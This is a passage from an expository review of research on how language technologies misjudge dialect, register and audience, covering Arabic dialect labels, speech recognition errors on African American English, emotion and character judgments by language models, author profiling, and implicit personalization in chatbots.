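Training data was the main obstacle. Native speakers had labelled only 1,120 tweets, at a cost of about $1,700, so the teams had to train their programs on older data with one location label per tweet. A separate yes-or-no classifier for each country, trained on such data, learns to reject sentences that people there would accept. The classifier for Egyptian Arabic, for example, treats tweets from Egypt as positive examples and all others as negative, even though many of the others are also valid in Egypt.

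Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification*, looked for these mistaken negatives by training classifiers in this way and recording how often each one agreed with a tweet's label during training. Tweets whose labels a classifier had trouble learning often turned out to be mislabelled. An Egyptian speaker checked ten tweets that were labelled as not Egyptian but that the Egyptian classifier had never classified that way, and accepted all ten as Egyptian.

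This method finds only some of the mistakes. The Egyptian classifier labelled about 7% of its negative examples as Egyptian at least once. But speakers from six countries checked 60 negative examples that the classifiers had always rejected, and accepted 12 of them. If one in five is typical, most of the mistaken negatives are among the tweets that the classifiers never flagged. The sample is small, but even at half that rate, the Egyptian classifier would have missed more mistakes than it could have flagged.

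Mekky and colleagues then used programs to create new training labels. For sentences with a middling level of dialectness, where overlap is hardest to judge, they used the language model GPT-4o. For sentences close to standard Arabic or full of dialect, they used classifiers whose negative examples were strongly dialectal tweets from non-neighbouring countries. The final program scored an F1 of 0.69 on 1,000 sentences judged by people from 11 countries, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier system. Introducing the training examples in stages added only 0.01, so most of the improvement probably came from the new labels. Because people had judged the test sentences, the program did not score higher merely by repeating GPT-4o's mistakes.

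Other languages have the same problem. Keleg and Magdy describe work by Gabriel Bernier-Colborne and colleagues, who found identical sentences with different labels in a collection of French from France, Switzerland, Belgium and Canada. Bernier-Colborne's team also recommended allowing several labels per sentence. Marcos Zampieri and colleagues tried a simpler solution for pairs of national varieties of Spanish, Portuguese and English, adding the option "both or neither". Programs predicted this label less accurately than the others. The sentences it covers may have little in common, since some would suit either country and others would suit neither.

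Allowing several labels can introduce a new weakness in a test that accepts any valid answer. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) rewrote American English conversations in eight other national varieties, using language models and rules that native speakers had checked. A conversation received extra labels if every change was also correct in another variety. Short conversations often had several labels, and small language models scored better on these than on long ones because they tended to answer "American" or "British" whatever the text, which is often correct when a conversation contains few clues.

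This pattern persisted in larger models. Claude Opus 4.1 identified Canadian English correctly 33% of the time and called it American 31% of the time. Such guesses earn less credit on a test that requires every valid label, as the 2024 Arabic contest did, because a program that always answers "American" misses the others.

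## How strongly a speaker uses a dialect, and how errors follow

An Arabic comment can be more or less dialectal, and so can the speech of someone who uses African American English (AAE). Many Black Americans speak this variety, which has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. Studies of speech recognition have mostly compared Black and white speakers, but race and dialect are different. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* that not all Black Americans use AAE and that not everyone who uses it is Black.

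A speech recogniser does not require a label for the speaker's race or dialect, so wrong labels do not cause its errors. But labels affect how researchers measure those errors, and comparing two groups can hide which speakers the recogniser transcribes least accurately.

### Counting the features of a dialect

Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly. "The bus be late" means the bus is often late, whether or not it is late today. The null copula is the absence of "is" or "are", as in "she happy". AAE speakers leave out the verb only in the present tense and only where standard English allows a contraction, so someone might say "she happy" but not "I know where she". Consonant cluster reduction drops the last consonant of a group at the end of a word, which turns "test" into "tes'". Mojarad and Tang (2026) note in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to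 ASR Bias in African American English* that other English speakers do this too, especially when the next word starts with a consonant.

Dialect density measures how many such features a stretch of speech contains for its length:

dialect density = number of dialect features / number of words

Suppose a woman tells her sister, "The bus be late, and my boss mad about it," and pronounces "and" as "an'". She has used three dialect features in ten words (habitual "be", a null copula and a reduced cluster), so the density is 0.30. At work she tells her boss, "The bus is usually late, and I just missed it," and the only feature in ten words is "jus'" for "just", so the density is 0.10. A dataset that labels her as an AAE speaker stores the same value for both utterances.

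People also shift their speech in this way when they talk to machines. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors made African American users feel "othered", and Mojarad and Tang add that these users changed how they spoke to be understood. Recordings from voice assistants may therefore contain less AAE than the same people's conversations. A company that tested a recogniser on such recordings would underestimate its errors on ordinary speech.

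### Density and speech recognition errors

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) used density to interpret a large gap between Black and white speakers in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched for length and for the speaker's age and gender, and compared each automatic transcript with a human one:

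word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the human transcript

The error rate averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser did best, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%.

A linguist then counted AAE features in 50 clips from each of the three places where the Black speakers had given interviews.

| Interview site | Speakers | AAE features per 100 words | Median error rate |
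|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | Black | 19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | Black | 8.8 | 31% |
| Rochester, New York | Black | 4.7 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California | White | not counted | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California | White | not counted | 15% |

Black speakers in Rochester had nearly the same error rate as white speakers in Sacramento, so race alone is a poor predictor of a recogniser's accuracy. Dialect density does not fully explain the differences in error rate either. From Rochester to Washington, density rises by about four features per 100 words and the error rate rises by 11 points. From Washington to Princeville, density rises by another ten features per 100 words, but the error rate rises by only 7 points. If every feature caused the same number of errors, the second increase in the error rate would have been larger than the first.

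Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, ran four other recognisers on the same 150 clips. The correlation between density and error rate ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, so density accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation. Both measures are counts divided by the number of words, so the slope of the line relating them, which was between 0.8 and 1.1, means about one more error for each additional AAE feature.

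### Cassettes and film crews

The Princeville interviews had the highest dialect density and the most errors, but they were also the only interviews in Koenecke and colleagues' data recorded on cassette. Poor sound could explain some of the errors that seem to come from dialect. Koenecke and colleagues thought this was unlikely to affect their main results, but Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) tested the possibility in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*.

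Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had an error rate of 56% on the Princeville interviews, compared with 25% to 27% on interviews with Black speakers in two Georgia cities. When Li and colleagues ran it on 316 utterances by Black Princeville residents in a professionally recorded documentary, the error rate was 29%. If the people in the film spoke as the interviewees did, the poorer sound of the interview cassettes would explain most of the difference between Princeville and Georgia. But people may use less AAE in front of a film crew, and without a count of AAE features in the film, nobody can separate the effect of better sound from that of a different audience.

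Li and colleagues also found that the language used in Princeville differs from that of the other places. They trained small programs on the written transcripts from each place and measured how well each could predict the next character in transcripts from elsewhere. All six programs trained on other places did worst on Princeville. Tape quality has little effect on a transcript typed by a person, so dialect as well as sound quality probably contributed to the errors there.

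Interviewers recorded both the Rochester and Washington sets digitally in 2016, so cassettes cannot explain the 11-point difference between them. Other differences between the Black and white samples, which came from opposite sides of the country, are harder to rule out. Koenecke and colleagues compared 206 pairs of short phrases in which a Black and a white speaker had said the same words, and the average error rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers (19% against 10%). Wording cannot explain that gap, but sound quality or region still could, because the phrases came from the original recordings. Better evidence on region comes from Alicia Wassink and colleagues, who compared four ethnic groups within the Pacific Northwest and also found a higher error rate for AAE speakers.

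### Which features cause the errors

Mojarad and Tang compared utterances that contained a dialect feature with others that could have contained it but didn't, rather than comparing Black and white speakers. They used 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers, from the collection of interviews that had supplied Koenecke and colleagues' Black speakers. Their statistical models allowed for each speaker's usual error rate, so a speaker on a noisy tape was largely compared with herself. This removes much of the problem of uneven recording quality.

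The table gives each system's overall error rate and how many percentage points each feature added to an utterance's error rate. The researchers estimated the two effects separately, using utterances where only one of the two features could occur.

| System | Overall error rate | Added by a null copula | Added by a reduced cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, small training set | 56.4% | 9.7 | 0.8 |
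| Kaldi, large training set | 55.3% | 13.6 | 0.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| Whisper tiny | 28.5% | 11.7 | 0.5 |

The null copula had a large effect in every system. All five systems were less likely to transcribe a word correctly when its consonant cluster was reduced, but the effect of cluster reduction on the whole utterance was statistically significant only for the larger wav2vec model. A better system did not necessarily have less trouble with AAE, since the larger wav2vec model made fewer errors overall than the smaller one but had larger estimated effects for both features.

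A recogniser can often identify an unusually pronounced word from the words around it. In an earlier study, *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) explain that "tes'", a pronunciation of "test", differs by only one sound from 21 other words, including "guess" and "ten". When they added a language model, which predicts likely sequences of words, errors of this kind fell from 1,006 to 277. But relying on likely sequences could also make a recogniser turn "she happy" into "she's happy", because it has learned that a verb usually comes there.

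One wrong word in an eight-word utterance adds 12.5 points to the error rate, so inserting the missing verb could produce an effect about the size of the one in the table. Mojarad and Tang did not check what the systems transcribed at that point. They did find that when an utterance contained a null copula, the systems were less likely to correctly transcribe a word ending in a consonant cluster elsewhere in it. One possible reason is that people who leave out "is" when they are relaxed also use other AAE features in the same utterance. The researchers marked only two features, so some of the errors they linked to the null copula may have come from other features.

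The small effect of cluster reduction is less certain than the table suggests, because reduced clusters are hard to hear. Two people who listened for them agreed on only 60% of the words. The program that sorted the words for the study agreed with one listener 64% of the time and with the other 41%. Sorting mistakes make a real effect look smaller. If 80% of the words marked as reduced really were reduced, and 60% of those marked as full really were full, the measured effect would be only 40% of the true one. The null copula avoids this problem because it appears in the transcripts and the researchers checked each case by hand.

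Scoring can also exaggerate the errors that come from pronunciation. The human transcripts spell "test" in the usual way even when the speaker said "tes'", so a program that writes "tes" is marked wrong even though it transcribed the sound faithfully. This seems to happen fairly often with the wav2vec models.

Koenecke and colleagues attributed the racial gap to pronunciation rather than grammar. This seems to conflict with the large effect of the null copula, but their comparison of identical phrases could hardly have revealed an effect of grammar, since white speakers rarely leave out the verb. Pronunciation features were also seven times as common as grammatical ones in the clips the researchers counted, so they could cause more errors in total even if each had a smaller effect.

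Grammar clearly matters in at least one other case. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested Google's recogniser and Mozilla's DeepSpeech on habitual "be". Both made more errors on habitual "be" and the words around it than on other uses of "be". For example, a recogniser may transcribe "be comin'" as "became", which turns a habit into a single past event.

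When dialect features occur together, their effects might simply add up, or each feature might worsen the effect of the other. Mojarad and Tang tested this on 2,439 utterances in which both the null copula and cluster reduction could occur. They found no sign that the two features worsened each other's effects, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate interaction. A density score, which adds features up, is therefore a reasonable approximation in this respect.

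The five systems in this study are small or old by current standards, and how the latest ones handle AAE is less clear. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the gap between mainstream and minority accents had reliably narrowed in only two of eight datasets. But the minority accents mostly belonged to people who had learned English as a second language. Chang and colleagues mention that Google's Universal Speech Model, trained on 12 million hours of audio, reached an error rate of 11.2% on AAE interviews. High accuracy on AAE is therefore possible, but without a matching figure for white speakers, we cannot tell whether the gap has closed.

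### What an average for each group hides

Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 18% for white speakers and makes one additional error for every AAE feature. Half of the Black speakers in a test have a density of 0.02 and half have a density of 0.20, so their error rates are 20% and 38%. The average for Black speakers is 29%. A researcher who compares the two groups' averages would report a gap of 11 points, although the gap is 2 points for half of the Black speakers and 20 points for the other half.

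The reported gap also depends on who takes part. If four-fifths of the Black speakers had the lower dialect density, their average error rate would be about 24% and the gap would shrink to 6 points, even though the recogniser would be no more accurate for any speaker.

In Koenecke and colleagues' data, the average error rate was 1.8 times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers, but that average hides a larger gap in how often transcripts were unusable. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is considered useless, 23% of the Black speakers' clips had useless transcripts, about 14 times the 1.6% for white speakers.

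The error rate was 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women, and the men also had a higher density of AAE features (0.13 against 0.096). At about one extra error per feature, as in Chang and colleagues' results, density would explain only 3 of those 11 points. The error rate was also 4 points higher for white men than for white women, so some of the difference probably has nothing to do with AAE. The remaining 4 or so points may come from features that the linguist's list left out or from how the sample was chosen.

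A two-class label can still help improve a recogniser. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a program that sorts audio into AAE and mainstream English to find more AAE for training. Chang and colleagues report that this reduced the gap in error rates between the two by 38.5%. The program had to find enough AAE audio, but it did not have to measure how much AAE each speaker used.

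Recognition errors can also affect later judgments of the speaker. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied programs that rated tutors on what they said to students. Human transcripts showed that the Black tutors' teaching was of higher quality, but this advantage disappeared in automatic transcripts. Training the recogniser on more Black speech reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Anger in tweets

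Programs also misjudge AAE in writing, where no speech recogniser is involved. Dorn and colleagues tested programs that detect emotions on tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. They scored each tweet from 0 to 1 for each feature on a list, which included habitual "be", the null copula, "ain't" and slang. They then averaged the scores, so their measure of density is relative to the list of features, not to the number of words. They chose 875 tweets for people to label, about half of which scored at least 0.07, which they counted as high.

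SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the low-density tweets that people had judged free of it, and in 60% of the high-density ones. Three other programs, including the language model GPT-4o mini, made this error less often, but their error rates were also 2.3 to 2.8 times as high for high-density tweets as for low-density ones. GPT-4o mini also missed joy four times as often in the high-density tweets.

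Three African American speakers of AAE and nine people who did not speak it labelled the tweets, but only the three speakers decided the labels for high-density tweets. The speakers reported more of every emotion, including anger, than the non-speakers did, except for disgust in high-density tweets. The n-word, which some AAE speakers use among friends without hostility, influenced the non-speakers' labels more than the speakers' labels. The programs also relied heavily on swear words.

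This points to a likely cause, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. Two of the features that raised a tweet's density score were the n-word and expressions with "ass", such as "a random-ass bar", so high-density tweets were bound to contain more offensive words. A program that mistakes swearing for anger would do worse on them even if it handled the rest of AAE perfectly. Leaving these two features out of the score would show how much of the effect remains.

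The labels for the two sets of tweets also came from different people. One or two AAE speakers labelled each high-density tweet, while the low-density tweets had more labels on average, mostly from people who did not speak AAE. Since the three AAE speakers also labelled some low-density tweets, using only their judgments for both sets would make the comparison fairer. The absolute rates deserve less weight than the ratios, because the researchers counted an emotion as present if its SpanEmo score was at least 0.05. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false detections in both sets.

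### Judgments about the speaker

Language models can also draw conclusions about a person's character from dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapting a sociolinguistic method in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers gave 12 language models texts in AAE and in standard American English and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. In one version, each pair of texts had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up", so the topic could not explain a difference in the answers.

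The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". But when the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". A test that used only the racial label would have missed the negative stereotypes. In hypothetical decisions, the models were more likely to give writers of AAE less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death.

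Here too, texts with more AAE features produced stronger negative stereotypes. Each of eight features produced them on its own, though some had much stronger effects than others. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the models responded negatively to any dialect or any departure from standard English, and found that neither tendency could adequately explain the results.

These decisions were hypothetical, and the models were given only a short text, whereas a real employer would also have a CV. GPT-4 was the newest model tested, so the results do not show how current models judge speakers of AAE. Dorn and colleagues' results suggest that a slightly newer model, GPT-4o mini, still interpreted AAE too negatively, but they concern the emotion in a tweet, not the character of its author.

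### What density leaves out

Density gives every feature the same weight. "She happy about it" and "I just missed it", with "just" pronounced "jus'", each contain one feature in four words, a density of 0.25. But Mojarad and Tang's results suggest that a recogniser is likely to have more trouble with the missing "is" (the null copula) in the first sentence. Hofmann and colleagues likewise found that some features provoke stronger stereotypes than others.

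The score also depends on the list of features. The woman's remark to her sister has a density of 0.30 if pronunciation counts and 0.20 if only grammar does. In Koenecke and colleagues' clips, seven in eight features involved pronunciation, and most of these would not appear in a tweet. Dorn and colleagues added slang and swear words and divided by the number of features on their list, so their 0.07 does not mean seven features per 100 words. The two studies' scores are therefore not comparable, although both are presented as measures of how much AAE a text contains.

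Even with an agreed list, short utterances give unreliable scores. A single feature in five words produces a density of 0.20, slightly above the average for Princeville. The topic and the sentences used also affect the score, because a speaker can use habitual "be" only when talking about habits, and can leave out "is" only in a sentence that calls for it. This problem could be avoided by measuring how often a speaker leaves out "is" or "are" as a share of the times she could have done so, but each feature would then need a separate rate.

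Dialect density would predict errors better if features that cause more errors counted for more. But the right weights would differ between systems, and between the tasks of recognising speech and judging a speaker's character. The same woman saying the same sentence would then have one density for Whisper and another for GPT-4, and the score would no longer measure how strongly she uses the dialect.

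## Register, audience and topic mistaken for identity

A woman may use more dialect with her sister than with her boss. A label for her background can be correct and permanent even though the evidence in her speech changes with the situation. Programs that infer gender or age from text have only this kind of evidence, so they can mistake a difference between situations for a difference between people.

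### Dialect and register

*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) sorts language varieties by who produces them, in what situation and when. In this scheme, a dialect is the language of people with a particular social background. A register is the language that people of any background use in a particular situation, such as a phone call or a news report. A period is the language of a span of time. Every text belongs to a dialect, a register and a period at once. A novel that a Scottish woman wrote in 1950 reflects her background, the conventions of novels and the English of the time.

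Author profiling tries to recover the writer's background from this mixture. Suppose the training data consist of teenagers' messages to friends and adults' emails to colleagues. The word "lol" will separate the two groups well, but nobody can tell from these data whether it marks teenagers or messages to friends. Even if every age label is correct, a program trained on these data will probably mistake an adult's messages to friends for a teenager's, and a teenager's job application for an adult's.

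Li, Dunn and Nini (2022), in *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages*, imagine two people who each write a business email and talk with friends. They say that research on authorship suggests the two emails would typically be more alike than an email and a conversation by the same person. Their own study compared tweets with Wikipedia articles and found stable differences between the two registers across languages. It did not test the claim about individuals directly, because a Wikipedia article can have many authors and the study did not follow the same people from one site to the other.

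### Writing for an audience

Suppose a 17-year-old girl who has not finished an essay writes to her teacher, "I am sorry that my essay is late. Would it be possible to have an extension until Friday?" A minute later she writes to a friend, "havent even started lol, begging for friday". Someone who saw only the first message might take her for an adult, but would probably guess her age about right from the second alone.

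In *Language style as audience design* (1984), the linguist Allan Bell explained such shifts by arguing that a speaker's style is mainly a response to the people listening. The person addressed has the most influence, and others who can hear have less. Topic and setting matter because people associate them with certain kinds of listener. The girl might write formally about her essay even in a private notebook because she associates essays with teachers. Speakers can also use a style to change the situation, as when someone drops a formal tone to make a meeting friendlier.

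Accommodation means adjusting one's language to the person addressed. The 16-year-old boy in the Dutch guessing game may have been doing this with his female friends.

Bell was arguing against Labov's view that style depends on how much attention people pay to their speech. Some New Zealand newsreaders worked for two or more radio stations that shared studios, and switched between them during the day. They consistently used different styles for different stations. They were reading news aloud each time, and it is hard to see why they would have paid more attention to their speech for one station than for another.

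Bell also reanalysed an experiment that Labov had cited as evidence. The psychologist George Mahl sometimes played noise through a man's headphones so that he could not hear himself, and sometimes turned him away from the interviewer. Turning him away lowered his use of the standard "th" in words like "thing" by 24 percentage points without noise and by 9 points with it. Noise lowered it by 10 points when he faced the interviewer but raised it by 5 when he did not. For the "th" in "them", however, noise had the larger effect, at 13 points compared with 4 for turning him away. These figures come from one man, so they are much weaker evidence than the newsreader data.

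Whether such shifts matter for profiling depends on how large they are compared with the differences between groups. Bell held that people shift style by borrowing from how other groups speak, and that one speaker's style normally varies less than speech varies across the community. If so, style shifts could not usually hide the difference between the highest and lowest social classes.

Shifts between careful and casual speech can hide smaller differences between social classes. Suppose that the share of "walkin'" for "walking" in casual speech runs from 10% in the highest class to 85% in the lowest. Suppose also that a salesman says "walkin'" 20% of the time in careful speech and 40% in casual speech, while a pipefitter goes from 40% to 60%. Each man shifts by 20 points, much less than the 75 points between the highest and lowest classes, but a program cannot use a 40% rate alone to distinguish,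 in a phrase of Labov's that Bell quotes, "a casual salesman from a careful pipefitter".

People also adjust to their audience online. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a study of multilingual Twitter users in the Netherlands, who wrote more often in Dutch when addressing a large audience and often switched to a minority language within conversations. Tatman (2015) cites work by Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues finding that Twitter users adapt their language to each other's, to a degree that depends on their social network. Jacob Eisenstein, who studied how audience size affects the words people use on Twitter, told Georgia Tech that for many users non-standard English is "not a question of ability", because they keep standard English for the situations that call for it.

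Audience and topic are hard to separate in such data, because people tell the public about different things than they tell their friends. This hardly matters for a program that guesses who wrote a tweet, because the same person's tweets provide different evidence on different occasions whether the audience or the topic changed.

### Diaries, filters and the gender gap in blogs

In 2003 a website called the Gender Genie began guessing the gender of a text's author by adding up weighted counts of common words that Argamon, Koppel and colleagues had linked to women or men. Herring and Paolillo (2006), in *Gender and genre variation in weblogs*, suspected that the use of some of these words depended on the kind of blog. Earlier research had found that more women than men wrote personal diaries, and that men wrote almost all "filters", blogs that comment on events outside the author's life.

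This difference alone could make women and men appear to write differently. In the invented example below, women and men use personal pronouns at the same rate within each genre.

| Authors | Diary entries | Pronouns per 100 words in diaries | Filter entries | Pronouns per 100 words in filters | Average over all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Men | 40 | 10 | 60 | 4 | 6.4 |

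If all the entries are the same length, women's average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and men's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. The gap of 2.4 pronouns equals the difference in the share of diaries (0.4) times the difference between the genres (6).

A program that attributes every diary entry to a woman and every filter entry to a man would be correct for 140 of these 200 entries, or 70%. It would misclassify every diary entry by a man and every filter entry by a woman, and more text of the same kind would not help. If half of each gender's entries were diaries, its accuracy would fall to 50%, the same as guessing.

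Herring and Paolillo built a balanced sample of this kind. They chose 127 entries from 44 blogs, with 31 to 33 entries for each combination of gender and genre, and took both genres from the same blog where possible. They then counted pronouns, which the earlier research had linked to women, and words such as "the", "a", "its" and numbers, which it had linked to men.

Neither set of words varied significantly with the author's gender overall. Diaries had more of the supposedly female words and filters more of the supposedly male ones, although the difference in male words was borderline (p = 0.051). In one man's diary entry, about 9% of the words were "female" and 6% "male". In a woman's entry about the Iraq war, about 3% were "female" and 10% "male".

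Some individual words still differed by gender. Women used "we" and "he" more, and men used more numbers, as Herring and Paolillo had predicted. But men used "you" more, and women used more quantifiers (words such as "some" and "many"), the opposite of what they had predicted.

The researchers also pasted 66 of the entries into the Gender Genie website, which guessed the author's gender correctly 45.5% of the time. When they counted "female" as a guess of "diary" and "male" as a guess of "filter", it was right for 40 of the 66 entries (61%). A result at least that far from half would occur by chance about one time in ten. The test is stronger evidence that the website did badly on a balanced sample than that it had been detecting genre.

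The study is strong evidence that genre can produce an apparent gender difference, but it does not show that women and men write alike within a genre. A sample of 44 blogs could easily miss a small difference, and the researchers counted only common grammatical words. They expected women and men to still differ in other ways, such as how assertive or polite they were. They also did not measure the gender gap in an unbalanced sample of the same blogs, so the claim that separating the genres made the gap disappear rests on a comparison with earlier studies.

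Argamon and Koppel's team predicted an author's gender with about 80% accuracy within fiction and within non-fiction, but accuracy dropped sharply when they ignored the distinction. Herring and Paolillo suggest that the gender differences might have disappeared altogether within narrower genres, which nobody had tested. Anna Janssen and Tamar Murachver had students write some passages about emotional subjects and others about politics, and topic affected the students' language more than anything else did. The researchers set the topics, so a preference for certain subjects cannot explain that result.

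Gender can still be useful for prediction. Herring and Paolillo point out that men's and women's blogs will often differ in practice because men and women tend to write different kinds of blog. A company could use that pattern, while it lasts, to estimate the share of women among bloggers. But the pattern would mislead a researcher who wants to know how women write, or anyone trying to infer the gender of a woman who blogs about politics.

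The Blog Authorship Corpus does not record whether an entry is a diary or a filter. Adding this information would let researchers see how much of a program's accuracy depends on genre. The gender label could stay as it is, because the missing information is about the text.

### A 17-year-old's formal answer

Lee gave three exam answers to language models to test whether the models treat formality as a sign of age. Students had written the answers by hand for an extra-credit question on a community college biology exam, "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A 17-year-old boy wrote that happiness is "a concept that has numerous interpretations" and that he was content with life but unsure whether he was happy. A 28-year-old woman listed things she was glad to have, such as a roof over her head and a car. A 45-year-old man wished for season tickets to a hockey team.

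In July 2026, the six models matched the answers to the labels "17M", "28F" and "45M". Random matching would get a third of the answers right. In the blind condition, the models had no information about where the answers came from. In another condition, Lee added a sentence telling them to consider that writers may adapt their register to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. In the open-ended condition, the models had no labels and estimated the ages themselves.

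| Model | Correct matches, blind | Gave the 17-year-old's answer to an adult, blind | Average stated confidence, blind | Correct matches with the audience instruction | Open-ended estimate of the 17-year-old's age correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 8% | 67% | 100% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 29% | 87% | 89% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 64% | 84% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 81% | 73% | 36% | 0% |
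| GPT-4o | 25% | 81% | 86% | 22% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 90% | 88% | 18% | 0% |

Three texts chosen to defy a stereotype show that this kind of error can happen, but not how often. The best model was right 94% of the time in the blind matching task, even on these answers. The study had no human readers, who might have made the same mistakes.

Lee attributes these errors to the models treating formal, hedged writing as a sign of maturity, and their stated reasons often mentioned emotional maturity. But the labels combined age with gender. The three weakest models attributed the boy's answer to the 28-year-old woman in 72 of 126 trials and to the 45-year-old man in 34. They may have associated writing about feelings with women as well as formality with adults. Repeating the test with age-only labels would separate these explanations.

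The open-ended condition avoids that problem because the models did not have to choose among labels that included a gender. All six models did much worse in this condition. Lee counted an estimate as correct if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17. Lee concludes that the models succeeded at matching partly by ruling out the other two ages.

However, the two scores are not directly comparable. A model that estimated the three ages as 22, 30 and 40 would match every answer correctly and still be wrong about the 17-year-old in the open-ended condition. The lower scores show that the models could not estimate his age precisely, but a model that had matched him correctly may still have estimated that he was the youngest.

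The audience instruction significantly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score, from 63% to 84%. Claude Fable 5 went from 94% to 100%, which could be chance, and the three weakest models showed no detectable change. The instruction mentions a student writing for a teacher, which is close to a hint that the formal answer might come from the youngest writer. The same instruction could make a model less accurate on a set of answers where the oldest writer wrote the formal one, but Lee did not test this.

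Describing the situation without explaining how it affects writing did not help. When Lee said only that the answers came from "a community-college biology final", Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Accuracy stayed at 94% when Lee called them answers to "a written survey". The answers did come from the exam, and mentioning it should have indicated that the writers had a teacher in mind. Lee suggests that the model may have read the description of the setting as information about the writers, but did not test this.

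The models' stated confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. DeepSeek V4 was the most confident and the least accurate. Across the matching conditions, confidence had a weak positive correlation with correctness for Claude Fable 5 (0.12), a negative one for Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, and almost none for the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes declined to answer, and in some of its refusals it wrote that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample. Most of these refusals came when Lee mentioned the exam.

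### Hobbies that outweigh what a user has said

Chatbots can make similar guesses about their users without being asked. In implicit personalization, a language model infers who the user is from indirect cues and changes its answers as a result. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether users' choice of topics could override what they had said about themselves.

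They simulated 14,000 conversations with three fairly small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In some conversations, the user began by stating an age, gender, race or income level, for example "Hello, I am a woman". In others, the user stated none of these. The user then asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. The topics were either neutral, such as bread or watching films, or stereotypically linked to one group, such as beer for men and miso soup for Asian people. In the clashing conversations, a user who had stated one identity asked about topics linked to another.

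To see what the models had inferred, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from the numbers inside the model as it processes the conversation. The table shows how often the probe still identified the stated group after six rounds, first with neutral topics and then with clashing ones. Each figure is an average over the groups.

| Stated attribute | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
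|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 87% → 85% | 99% → 96% | 67% → 60% |
| Gender | 94% → 52% | 94% → 66% | 44% → 23% |
| Race | 100% → 52% | 91% → 85% | 75% → 80% |
| Income level | 100% → 87% | 99% → 86% | 92% → 69% |

Topics that clashed with the stated identity strongly affected how all three models identified gender, but only Gemma showed a large effect for race. Identification of age was fairly stable in every model, perhaps because the researchers chose topics that were weaker clues. OLMo identified the stated gender less than half the time even with neutral topics, so most of that information was lost without any stereotype to conflict with it.

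The probe is an imperfect measure. The researchers trained it only on users' introductions, and it could behave oddly later in a conversation. When Gemma's users never mentioned their age and discussed only neutral topics, the probe classed all of them as children by the end of the conversation. It could also detect the conversation's topic even if the model didn't use that information to answer.

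But other measures support the result for gender. The researchers gave each model the start of a sentence about the user's gender and checked which next word had the highest probability. When men talked about stereotypically female topics, Gemma's most probable next word was a word for a man in 51% of conversations, compared with almost 100% when they talked about neutral topics.

Gemma's answers changed too, but less often. The researchers asked it for things that depend on the user's gender, such as a story about the user's favourite hobby. When men had discussed stereotypically female topics, 8.6% of its answers referred to them only as women, up from 0.6% after neutral topics. When women had discussed stereotypically male topics, 7.8% of its answers referred to them only as men, up from zero.

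Asking a model directly would not have revealed this. When the user asked "What is my gender?", none of the three models named the stereotyped gender. They gave the stated one or, in many cases, avoided the question.

The test was harsh because all six topics pointed to the same group, whereas a real user's interests are usually more mixed. A model can also reasonably treat a hobby as some evidence of who users are when they have said nothing about themselves, because many of the topics reflected groups' actual preferences. But once a man has said he is a man, his interest in clothing design is no reason to doubt it.

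Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by steering, which means changing the numbers inside a model while it generates text. They took the pattern that the probe used to recognise the stated group, multiplied it by a chosen factor, and added it to ten of the model's layers. Each model then favoured a word for the stated group in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups it did so in every conversation. The answers also mentioned that group more often. If the factor was too large, the text broke down. In one example, Gemma repeated a phrase about a "son" until it reached the length limit.

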